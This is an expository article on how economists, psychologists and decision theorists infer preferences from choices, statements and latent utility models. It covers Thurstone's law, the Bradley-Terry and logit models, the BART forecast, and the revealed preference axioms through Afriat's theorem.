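# Revealed, stated and latent preference in economics, decision theory and machine learning

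## Preference, utility and the basic terms

A person has a preference between two things when she would rather have one than the other. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people buy, decision theorists use them to work out what it is rational to do, and some philosophers judge how well a person's life is going by how far it satisfies her preferences. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so researchers infer it from what a person chooses (revealed preference), take it from what she says (stated preference), or posit something unobserved behind both (latent preference).

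Suppose a woman buys a packet of cigarettes every day. She tells a friend who asks that she would rather not smoke, and if she considered the facts with a clear head, she would choose to stop. Does she prefer to smoke? Anyone judging by her purchases will say yes, since she could keep the money each day but spends it, while anyone judging by her words will say no. Someone who wants to know what would be good for her may set aside both and consider what she would choose on reflection. A psychologist might look for what produces both the purchases and the words, and might find a craving and a wish to be rid of it, but no overall preference that resolves the conflict.

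Many smokers are in her position. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, estimated from a national household survey that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. About two thirds (67.7%) wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded, which meant staying off cigarettes for at least six months. An attempt to quit is also a choice, so a woman who throws away a packet on Monday and buys another on Wednesday has chosen both to quit and to smoke. These figures are self-reports that nobody checked with a biochemical test, and VanFrank and colleagues warn that faulty memory and the wish to look good may have affected the answers.

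### Rankings

A preference relation ranks a person's options in pairs, where A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B for her. She strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) when both hold. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes, economists usually take the options to be bundles of goods, while most philosophers take them to be propositions, that is, ways the world might be. A packet of cigarettes is a good, while being a smoker at sixty is a way the world might be. How the smoker ranks packets against money need not settle how she ranks being a smoker at sixty against not being one.

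A preference relation is complete if, for any two options A and B, the person either prefers one or ranks them equally (A ≽ B, B ≽ A or both). Most economic models make this strong assumption. A person may have a gap in her ranking only because she has not thought about the options, and reflection would lead her to rank them in one particular way. In other cases, she could rank them in several ways and nothing yet determines which. She may also be unable to rank them at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

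Such a gap differs from indifference, and adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two. Suppose she is indifferent between A and B, and someone adds a pound to A. If she prefers A with the pound to A alone, and her preferences are consistent, she must now prefer it to B. But a person who cannot compare pandas with pyramids still cannot compare them when a pound is added to one side.

"Hang together" here means transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The best-known argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. She starts with A. A dealer offers her C for A and ten cents, then B for C and ten cents, then A for B and ten cents. She has A again but is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that she ranks combinations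 of stamps and money as well as stamps, and that each swap is still worth some further sum to her however much she has already paid. Critics have questioned both assumptions. A collector who notices what is happening can also avoid the loss by refusing to trade, without giving up her cyclic preferences.

In other cases, however, sensible people seem to violate transitivity. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee are lined up, the first with no sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person with a pain device in his body who receives $10,000 each time he turns the dial up one notch, and who may never turn it back. Each turn is worth taking, but in the end he would gladly give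 up the fortune to be back at zero. The smoker is in a similar position, since no single cigarette makes a noticeable difference to her health. Such cases make it plausible that real people's preferences are sometimes intransitive. Whether a rational person's preferences could be intransitive is a further question, and much of economics treats transitivity as a condition of rationality.

### Numbers for rankings

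A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number and equally good options get the same one. No utility function can represent a cycle, because the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Nor can one represent a gap, since of any two numbers one is larger or they are equal. For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are also enough, because each option can be assigned the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as. If A is strictly better than B, A's count includes every option in B's count plus A itself, so A's number is higher. Infinite sets of options need a further condition, which rules out, for instance, ranking bundles of two goods by the exact quantity of one and using the other only to break ties.

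The numbers contain less information than they appear to. Suppose on a calm morning the smoker ranks quitting above cutting down to five cigarettes a day, and cutting down above still smoking twenty.

| Option | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 3 | 100 | 32 |
| Cut down to five a day | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Carry on with twenty a day | 1 | 1 | 12 |

As ordinal utilities, u and v are equivalent, because an ordinal utility function represents only the order of the options, and both put them in her order. Any other numbers in that order would do as well. Cardinal utility adds information about the gaps between options. On u, the step from carrying on to cutting down is as large as the step from cutting down to quitting, whereas on v the upper step is 98 times the lower one, so u and v differ as cardinal utilities. The column w is ten times u plus two. Like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit,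 this rescaling keeps the relative size of the gaps the same, so u and w are equivalent even as cardinal utilities.

Choices under risk can reveal the gaps. Suppose she can choose between a treatment that will either make her quit or leave her at twenty a day, with equal probability, and a certain cut to five. If she chooses by average utility, the two options are equal under u (2 against 2) and w (22 against 22), but the treatment is far better under v (50.5 against 2). Choosing by average utility is a large assumption, and decision theorists spent the middle of the twentieth century studying what would justify it.

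Earlier economists thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure that explained people's choices. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early 1900s that nobody could accurately measure such a quantity and that social scientists should make do with comparisons. Since then, economists have started with the ranking and used utility numbers only to represent it. An economist who gives the daily packet a higher utility than the money is therefore not claiming that the person who chooses it enjoys it.

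### Revealed, stated and three kinds of latent

A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer defines by, or infers from, the choices a person actually makes among available options. A stated preference is a ranking or valuation that a person gives in answer to a question, usually about hypothetical options. A smoker in a shop can buy a packet of cigarettes or keep her money, but she cannot buy a life without the craving, so her purchases don't show whether she would prefer one. A researcher can ask her about that option, and can also ask people about their preferences at times other than the moment of choice. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) points out that one can ask a diner four hours before dinner how many courses she plans to eat, while her behaviour shows only what she orders once she is there.

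"Latent preference" is harder, because the phrase has at least three meanings.

In statistics, latent preference means latent utility, an unobserved number that a model uses to account for observed choices or answers. A statistician who saw the smoker buy a packet on 27 days out of 30 could give buying a higher number than abstaining and attribute the other three days to random noise. The number summarises a pattern in her behaviour, and the statistician need not believe that anything in her head corresponds to it.

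Others mean a mental preference, a real psychological state that helps cause her choices and answers. On this view, there is a fact to discover about what she prefers, though it might be untidy.

The third meaning is idealised preference, what she would prefer if she were informed and free of error. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and with no mistakes of reasoning. She may never have been in that condition, so an idealised preference need not cause anything she does. Its content also depends on what counts as an error. The smoker already knows the risks, so a definition that corrected only her information might leave her purchases unchanged, while one that also corrected lapses of self-control would change them.

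Writers switch between these meanings, often without saying so. Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, observes that economists and philosophers use "true", "underlying" and "latent" for the preferences people would reveal if limits of attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control did not lead them into error. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, adopts his term "latent preference" when discussing the same idea. This is the idealised sense of preference, whereas a statistician would use "latent" for a number in a model.

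The slide is easiest to see where the formulas look alike. Beshears and colleagues consider people whose choices equal optimal behaviour plus noise that averages out to about zero, and they infer that an economist can learn something about the interests of a crowd's members from their average choice. A statistician's model of the smoker also has a systematic part and a noisy part, but the systematic part is her buying. Calling that buying optimal requires the further assumption that her errors cancel out over time, and a craving that pulls the same way every day does not cancel out. Beshears and colleagues recognise the difficulty and give the example of employees who put their retirement savings into their employer's shares, probably because of an error common to most of them.

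Sugden questions the link between the mental and idealised senses of preference. People who choose today which snack to receive in a week's time tend to choose the Mars bar if they are hungry now and the apple if they are not. Hunger probably draws their attention to what the Mars bar is good for, which explains both their choice and what they want when they make it. This explanation doesn't need a further "true" preference between the snacks that is unaffected by hunger. If Sugden is right, a psychologist could fully describe how the smoker decides without encountering her idealised preference, though that preference could still matter to someone asking what would be good for her.

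### What data can and cannot settle

Data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of them would single out one value. More data of the same kind will improve an estimate that is poor because the data are few, but without identification they can't determine the value. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten, for example, can't learn either number by confirming the sum again. The table above contains another example, since no number of choices among the three certain options would distinguish u from v.

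Beshears and colleagues describe a family that saves little. The family may care little about the distant future and have correctly forecast its health care costs, or it may care a good deal about the future and have underestimated those costs. Both explanations predict the same low saving, so a longer record of that saving may not help us tell which is right, but asking the family what it expects to pay might.

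The problem is sharper for idealised preferences. Laibson (2010) reports that after a year at a typical American firm, about 40% of employees have joined the workplace pension if they have to enrol themselves, 50% if enrolling takes one tick in a box, 70% if the firm requires everyone to choose, and 90% if the firm enrols everyone who does not object. He then asks which of these figures shows the preference that ought to count. More enrolment data will not answer that question. Favouring the 70% because nobody can drift into a required choice assumes that drift is the source of error, and the enrolment figures do not test that assumption. Laibson calls it "a philosophical position" to equate the preferences that describe behaviour with the ones that ought to guide policy.

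### Definition and evidence

Much of the disagreement about preference is over whether a choice constitutes a preference or is only evidence of one. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Under such a definition, a smoker cannot buy cigarettes against her preference, because her purchases define what she prefers. If her purchases are only evidence, they can mislead, and we can ask how often they do. What she says can likewise be treated as more behaviour, or as a report from the person best placed to observe her own mental states.

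At one company, two thirds of the employees who answered a survey said that they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months. Almost none did. An economist who defines preference by choice will conclude that they preferred to leave their contributions alone and that their survey answers committed them to nothing. Beshears and colleagues treat both the answers and the inaction as evidence, attribute the inaction to inertia, and want models that explain both. The two sides agree about what the employees said and did, so another survey there would not resolve their disagreement. If preference is defined by choice, a person cannot choose what she does not prefer, yet some smokers describe themselves as doing that. Economists who treat answers and choices as evidence have to say what they are evidence of, and there are three candidates, all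 called "latent".

These notions very likely coincide for a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but they do not for the smoker. The difference also matters for reward models, which are networks that engineers train to give higher scores to the outputs that human raters picked in comparisons. The claim that such a network captures human preferences could refer to any of these notions.

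The histories of these notions overlap. Psychologists were inferring latent scales from comparisons in 1927, eleven years before Samuelson's proposal. Survey researchers, decision theorists and philosophers developed their own versions while economists were still working out Samuelson's.

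## Latent utility inferred from comparisons, 1927 to 1974

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting or the seriousness of a crime. People struggle to put a number on either, but they can usually pick the better of two pieces of handwriting. The same judge may still pick one piece today and the other tomorrow. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two pieces are in quality. They are far apart if judges pick one over the other 99 times in 100, and close if judges pick it 55 times in 100.

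### Thurstone's law

Thurstone turned this idea into an equation in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. In his model, each piece of handwriting evokes a response in the judge that varies from one occasion to the next. He called this response the discriminal process and let readers think of it as "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical". The responses to a single piece follow a normal distribution. Its mean, S, is the scale value of the piece, and its standard deviation, σ, measures how ambiguous the piece is to the judge. When comparing two pieces, the judge has one response to each and picks the piece with the higher response.

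The difference between the two responses also follows a normal distribution, centred on S₁ − S₂. The judge picks piece 1 whenever the difference is above zero, so piece 1's share of the judgments depends only on how many standard deviations separate that centre from zero. Call this number x₁₂. Anyone can look it up in a table of the normal distribution (it is 0 for a share of 50% and about 1 for a share of 84%), and the law follows:

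S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two responses in one comparison. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both pieces, which raises r. A fine piece can also make the other look worse, which lowers it.

Five pieces of handwriting form ten pairs, which give ten equations. If r could differ from pair to pair, each equation would add an unknown and the equations would be unsolvable. With a single r for the whole set, there are nine unknowns: r itself, and a scale value and a dispersion σ for each of four pieces. The fifth piece sets the zero point and the unit. Thurstone also offered simpler versions. The simplest, Case V, sets r to zero and makes every σ equal, so the distance between two pieces is x₁₂ times a constant.

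He warned against assuming equal dispersions without a test, and gave an example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Suppose B lies above A by one standard deviation of A's responses, C lies above B by one standard deviation of B's, and each piece's standard deviation is one and a half times that of the piece before. Judges will then prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B. Anyone who used Case V here would wrongly conclude that the distances were equal.

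When people compare weights, an experimenter can check their answers on a balance. There is no such check when they compare handwriting or the seriousness of offences, which Thurstone later asked people to do. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he accepted that the percentages in his law were percentages of similar judgments, because there is no standard for deciding which judgments are correct.

### The logistic formula

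In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula. Each item has a positive strength π, and item i beats item j with probability π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the formula in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

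The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from an assumption about larger sets of options. His choice axiom implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks will still do so when the café adds juice. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. If it holds, each option can be assigned a strength, and the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all available options, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model.

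Thurstone's model of a fluctuating response gives the same result if the noise has a different distribution. Suppose that when a person chooses, option A is worth u(A) + a to her and option B is worth u(B) + b, where u is her latent utility and a and b are independent random noise. Let d = u(A) − u(B). She picks A when b < a + d.

Now let each noise term follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value no greater than x is exp(−e^(−x)). Its density, the derivative of that expression, is e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)). If a happens to equal x, she picks A with probability exp(−e^(−(x+d))), which is the same as exp(−e^(−d) · e^(−x)). Averaging over all the values that a might take gives

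P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)) · exp(−e^(−d) · e^(−x)) dx

= ∫ e^(−x) · exp(−(1 + e^(−d)) · e^(−x)) dx

where x runs from minus infinity to infinity. Substituting t = e^(−x) leaves the integral of exp(−(1 + e^(−d)) · t) from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). So

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in utility, which is also the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths e^u. The same calculation with more options gives Luce's rule.

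There is a psychological argument for the Gumbel distribution, besides its mathematical convenience. Hamilton and colleagues describe work from 1967 by Thompson and Singh, who supposed that a sensation results from a great many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of these stimuli, its distribution approaches Thurstone's normal curve, but if it is the strongest of them, its distribution approaches the Gumbel for most common kinds of stimulus.

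Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 75%. The odds are three to one in each case, so each gap in utility under the Bradley–Terry model is ln 3, or about 1.10. The gap between A and C is then about 2.20, or odds of nine to one, so the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. Thurstone's Case V predicts 91% from the same figures. Telling the two predictions apart would take a few thousand comparisons of A with C, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit very similarly in practice.

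The prediction can fail. If A beat C only 60% of the time, no three scores could reproduce all three percentages. If C usually beat A, no three scores could even rank every pair correctly.

### Zero point and scale

A person who always takes the best option available reveals only how she ranks her options. If her choices are noisy, she picks the less preferred of two options more often when they are close in utility, so an analyst can estimate the gap between them from how often she picks each one, provided that the analyst has assumed the right distribution of noise. If she picks A over B every time, the method fails because a larger gap always fits the data better than a smaller one, and the estimate grows without limit.

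The zero point is one of two things that remain undetermined even with unlimited data. The predictions depend only on differences between utilities, and adding five to every utility leaves those differences unchanged.

The other is the scale. A fuller version of the formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(u(A) − u(B))))

where the scale parameter μ is large when there is little noise. Choices determine the product of μ and the difference in utility, and never either one alone. A smoker who buys a packet on 27 days out of 30 has odds of nine to one in favour of buying, which gives a product of 2.20. Her neighbour buys on three days out of four, which gives 1.10. The neighbour may want cigarettes half as much. Or she may want them just as much, while her moods and company vary twice as much from day to day. A longer record of purchases would fit both explanations equally well.

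Analysts usually set μ to 1. This is harmless within one dataset, but comparing scores across people or datasets then requires assuming that the noise is the same in each. Researchers who combine survey answers with market purchases therefore estimate the relative noise of the two. Reward models use the same formula and have the same zero-point problem, because comparisons identify only differences between rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

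### From psychology to economics

McFadden (2000) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, that before the 1960s, economists who applied their theory to data mostly used market totals, which they treated as the purchases of one representative consumer. A representative consumer can buy a little less meat when the price rises, but this approach doesn't fit all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to take the train to work.

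The economist Jacob Marschak brought Thurstone's and Luce's results into economics in 1960, partly in work with H. D. Block. Marschak and Block asked which choice frequencies could come from a population in which every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the population ranks three options ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, although nobody's own preferences are cyclic. Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce that pattern, but a random utility model that allows any distribution of utilities across people can. However, each person can agree with at most two of those three comparisons, so the three shares cannot add up to more than 200%. Shares of 75% each would add up to 225%, so no population of people with consistent rankings could produce them.

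Daniel McFadden, then at Berkeley, explained in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) why random utility models appealed to economists. Such a model can describe one person who draws a new utility function at random before every choice and then picks the best option according to it. It can also describe a population of people with fixed but differing utility functions, from which a researcher draws one person at a time. Both produce the same choice frequencies, and the second is consistent with the standard economic assumption that people have stable preferences and act on them.

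Thurstone and McFadden attribute the noise to different sources, however. Thurstone's comes from the judge, whose response to the same handwriting fluctuates. He also extended his law to groups in which each judge compares each pair once, and thought this safe unless prejudice split the group "in some curious way". McFadden's commuter may know exactly what she wants every morning, but her choice looks random to the researcher, who doesn't know that she has a bad knee or collects a child on the way home. Economists still work with both sources of randomness, as *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains, and they cannot separate the two using a single choice from each person.

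Choice frequencies also do not always show which tastes go together. Suppose everyone prefers tea and coffee to juice and water, half prefer tea to coffee, and half prefer juice to water. In one town, all the tea drinkers prefer juice to water and all the coffee drinkers prefer water to juice. In another town, these pairings are reversed. A café's sales will be the same in both towns, whatever selection of the four drinks it offers. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) reviews ways around this problem, including restricting the preferences people may have and collecting richer data. Following individual customers from one choice to the next would be enough to tell the two towns apart.

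McFadden also made the model practical in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published as a book chapter in 1974. He built each option's score from its features, such as travel time and fare, each multiplied by a weight that the researcher estimates, rather than giving every option a separate score. The model can therefore score an option that doesn't exist yet from its travel time and fare. The weights can also be used to value time in money. If an extra minute of travel lowers utility by 0.04 and an extra dollar lowers it by 0.40, a minute is worth ten cents. Changing μ multiplies both weights equally, so this value does not depend on the scale.

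### The BART forecast

McFadden tested the method on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new electric railway that San Francisco was building. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, before the system was fully running, predicted how they would travel to work, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. Access Magazine (2002) printed the results with McFadden's account of the project.

| Journey to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error (percentage points) |
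|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Shared car | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

Officials had forecast that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. BART's planners had also expected 258,500 riders in 1975, about double the actual 131,400, according to Access Magazine.

The model's forecasts were far more accurate than the planners', but its near-perfect figure for BART overstates how well it worked. Its forecast for solo driving was off by four percentage points, and it overpredicted bus use by more than a fifth. McFadden himself wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and so underestimated the importance of access by car or bus. The BART forecast was accurate partly because errors cancelled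 out, which might not happen in another city.

### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's axiom causes trouble in forecasting demand for a new railway, because the railway adds an option to the list. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each kind of bus. Under Luce's rule, the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, and the odds between the red bus and the blue bus are even too, so each option gets a third. The rule therefore wrongly predicts that repainting the buses will cut the share of commuters who drive from a half to a third.

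The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in 1960, a year after Luce published the axiom. The mistake is to treat the noise as independent. A commuter who dislikes the red bus for a reason the researcher cannot see, such as a long walk to the stop, will dislike the blue bus for the same reason.

Replacing the Gumbel distribution with another shape doesn't help as long as the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. McFadden showed why with a choice between a pony and two bicycles. If each of the three is chosen half the time against each of the others, a model that depends only on average utilities has to give all three the same average, so it predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time when all three are available. To predict a half for the pony and a quarter for each bicycle, the model has to represent the similarity between the bicycles.

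The same flaw may have affected the BART forecast. Economists call a model built on Luce's rule a logit model. It assumes that a new option takes customers from all the existing ones in proportion to their shares. BART is more like a bus than a car, so a logit model would predict too few riders switching from buses and too many from cars. The forecast did overestimate bus use and underestimate driving alone, although other mistakes could have had the same effect.

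Economists developed several repairs, including nested logit, which sorts the options into groups and lets the members of a group share some of their noise. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how much they share, from none at 1 to almost all near 0. If the car and the two buses are equally attractive, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ), which rises from a third to a half as λ falls from 1 towards 0. The researcher has to choose the groups in advance.

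Probit models return to Thurstone's normal distribution and can allow the noise in any two options to be correlated. Their choice probabilities have no simple formula, which made them hard to compute, and in 1976 McFadden judged the calculation impractical with more than four options. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) proposed a version they considered feasible and called independence of irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

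Mixed logit lets the weights on time, cost and other features differ from person to person, and averages the logit formula over the population. Suppose half the town strongly prefers cars and half strongly prefers buses. When the blue buses appear, the first half keeps driving and the second half divides evenly between the colours, so cars sensibly keep half the commuters and each colour of bus gets a quarter. The town as a whole violates Luce's axiom even though every commuter obeys it. If tastes are allowed to vary freely enough, a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. That makes it useful for forecasting, but it also makes a good fit weak evidence for any particular account of how people choose.

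### What "latent" means here

Latent utility in these models has to fit the data but need not correspond to anything in the chooser's mind. Thurstone called his scale "at best an artificial construct" and said that if it had any physical reality, nobody had the remotest idea what that might be like.

He did think the construct could fail a test. Suppose a researcher spaces out a set of handwriting samples so that the responses to one of them follow a normal curve. The responses to its neighbours should then follow normal curves on the same spacing, and if they don't, the scale is wrong. The prediction that A will beat C 90% of the time is the same kind of test. If a set of comparisons passes, one number per item is enough to summarise it.

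It shows much less about how the comparisons came about, because very different processes lead to the same formula. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations of the Bradley–Terry model. In one, two possible responses occur at random moments, at different rates, and whichever happens first is the choice, without anyone weighing utilities. The latent scores of Zermelo's chess players measure how well they play rather than what anyone prefers.

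## Revealed preference in consumer theory, 1938 to 1982

While psychologists were building scales of latent utility, some economists wanted a theory of buying that didn't need utility. They had already given up measuring pleasure. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen based consumer theory on indifference curves, each of which joins bundles of goods that a consumer ranks equally. To get sensible predictions, they had to assume that as she trades one good for another, she will give up less and less of the first for each further unit of the second.

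In 1938 Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, asked why anyone should believe this. Justifying it by the plausible market demand it led to was circular, he argued, and many people would not accept introspection as a reason. He complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from three postulates about purchases: prices and income determine a single bundle, doubling all prices and income leaves that bundle unchanged, and the buyer does not contradict herself. The third became the weak axiom of revealed preference.

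### The weak and strong axioms

A buyer reveals a preference for bundle x over a different bundle y when she buys x although y would have cost no more. The weak axiom requires that a buyer who reveals a preference for x over y never reveals a preference for y over x.

Suppose apples cost £1 a kilo and pears £2, and a buyer spends £10 on two kilos of apples and four of pears. Four kilos of apples and two of pears would have cost her £8. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends £10 on four kilos of apples and two of pears, when the first week's basket would have cost £8. In both weeks she bought more of the more expensive fruit. Each basket is revealed preferred to the other, which violates the weak axiom. No single ranking on which more fruit is always better could have produced both purchases, though she may have had a good reason for them, such as a guest who likes pears.

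With only two goods, the weak axiom is enough to guarantee that some consistent ranking lies behind a buyer's demand. With three goods it is not. Here is a buyer who spends £2 a week on fruit:

| Week | Apples, per kilo | Pears, per kilo | Plums, per kilo | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | £3 | A kilo of apples |
| 2 | £3 | £2 | £1 | A kilo of pears |
| 3 | £1 | £3 | £2 | A kilo of plums |

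Her choices in any two of these weeks are consistent with each other. For example, she buys apples in week 1 although pears are cheaper, and buys pears in week 2 when she cannot afford the apples. Yet her choices together reveal a preference for apples over pears, pears over plums, and plums over apples.

Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such cycles in 1950 with the strong axiom, which requires that no chain of revealed preferences among different bundles, however long, leads back to its start. He proved that a buyer's demand obeys the strong axiom if and only if well-behaved preferences could have generated it. Whether the weak axiom implies the strong one remained in doubt until 1960, when David Gale constructed a system of demand that satisfies the weak axiom but violates the strong one.

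Kenneth Arrow had meanwhile found a way to make the weak axiom sufficient. According to lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac, Arrow applied the axiom to choices from any finite set of options, not only the sets defined by prices and a budget. If the buyer in the table could choose a free kilo of any one of the three fruits, whatever she took would contradict one of her earlier choices. Taking the apples, for example, would contradict her choice of plums over apples. But a shop may never offer her that choice, so her purchases may never reveal the cycle in this way.

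### From eliminating utility to recovering it

Houthakker's proof changed the purpose of the theory. The weak axiom implied every restriction that ordinal utility theory places on demand except Eugene Slutsky's symmetry condition. Suppose a buyer is compensated for any small price rise. Slutsky's condition requires a rise in the price of apples to have the same effect on her demand for pears as an equal rise in the price of pears has on her demand for apples. This condition makes it possible to recover a utility function from demand.

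In 1938 Samuelson thought the missing condition mattered little to anyone willing to do without utility. He introduced the phrase "revealed preference" only in 1948, when his goal was to construct a buyer's indifference curves from her purchases. By 1950 he wanted to derive everything that ordinal utility theory implied about demand, and he welcomed the strong axiom because it supplied the missing condition. Houthakker later remarked that the condition Samuelson had rejected in 1938 seemed to have become "the cornerstone in 1950".

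Wong, in *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, argued that Samuelson's papers were inconsistent with one another. If the finished theory is equivalent to the theory of preferences, it doesn't break with the tradition of explaining purchases by preferences, and it inherits the controversies that Samuelson hoped to escape. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, agrees that Samuelson went back on his promise and suggests why his colleagues didn't mind. They wanted a theory that looked scientific, which meant observable evidence, but they also wanted a consumer who freely chooses what she likes best, which a theory of mere behaviour would not have given them.

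Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, rejects this account of Samuelson. On his reading of the Harvard work, Samuelson tried out conflicting approaches in 1936 and 1937 and supported ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938, so he had little to change his mind about ten years later. A passage that Wong quotes from another of Samuelson's 1938 papers gives this some support. Samuelson wrote there that his new postulates led to a theory that "included all the elements of the previous analysis", though he could have written that even if he wanted to abolish utility, provided he meant only the predictions. His hostility to the utility concept in the first paper is hard to explain away, but it seems to have been brief. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes revealed preference as a family of sharply different theories, and the versions of 1938 and 1950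 differ over whether there is a preference to reveal.

### Afriat's theorem

Houthakker's result concerns a complete demand function, which gives the bundle a buyer would choose at every combination of prices and income, but real records are short lists of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to test such a list, and Hal Varian made the test widely known in 1982.

Varian's generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, allows for ties. A buyer who takes two apples on Monday and two pears on Tuesday, at the same prices and for the same money, violates the strong axiom, although she may be indifferent between them. GARP permits her choices because it prohibits only cycles in which at least one rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the one she bought.

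Let p·x be the cost of bundle x at prices p. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem as the equivalence of four claims about any finite list of purchases x₁, x₂ and so on, made at prices p₁, p₂ and so on:

1. The purchases are rationalisable by a ranking on which every bundle has a slightly different bundle nearby that is better.
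2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. The purchases are rationalisable by a utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave.

The condition in the first claim is necessary because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything. "Concave" in the fourth claim means roughly that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities.

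As Isaac explains, uₜ can be read as the utility of the bundle she bought on occasion t, and λₜ as the extra utility another pound would have brought her then. The inequality limits how good any other bundle can be. If bundle s would have cost £3 more than the one she bought, its utility can exceed uₜ by at most 3λₜ. If it would have cost £3 less, its utility must be at least 3λₜ below uₜ, or she would have bought it and spent the change.

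For the buyer of apples and pears, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. Any cycle that GARP prohibits leads to the same kind of contradiction.

The numbers also exist whenever there is no such cycle, though this is less obvious. We leave out ties, which only need more care. Without cycles, we can list the bundles from best to worst so that she never reveals a preference for a lower bundle over a higher one. So when she bought any bundle on the list, all those above it were too expensive for her. We give the top bundle any utility and any positive λ, then set the second bundle's utility low enough to satisfy the limit from the top bundle. The top bundle must also satisfy the limit from the second, and a large enough λ₂ ensures this because the top bundle cost more than the second when she bought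 the second. We continue down the list in the same way, choosing a low enough u and then a high enough λ for each bundle.

These numbers define a utility function. Each purchase t sets an upper limit, uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ), on the utility of every bundle x, and the function gives each bundle the lowest of its limits. The bundle she bought, xₜ, gets utility uₜ, because the inequalities ensure that no other limit is lower. Any other bundle she could have afforded on that occasion cost no more than xₜ, so its limit from that purchase is at most uₜ. Its utility is therefore no higher than that of the bundle she bought.

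If any ranking that satisfies the first claim can explain a finite record of purchases, a continuous and concave utility function can explain it too. So no such record could show that a consistent buyer's preferences lack those properties.

### Measuring how inconsistent a buyer is

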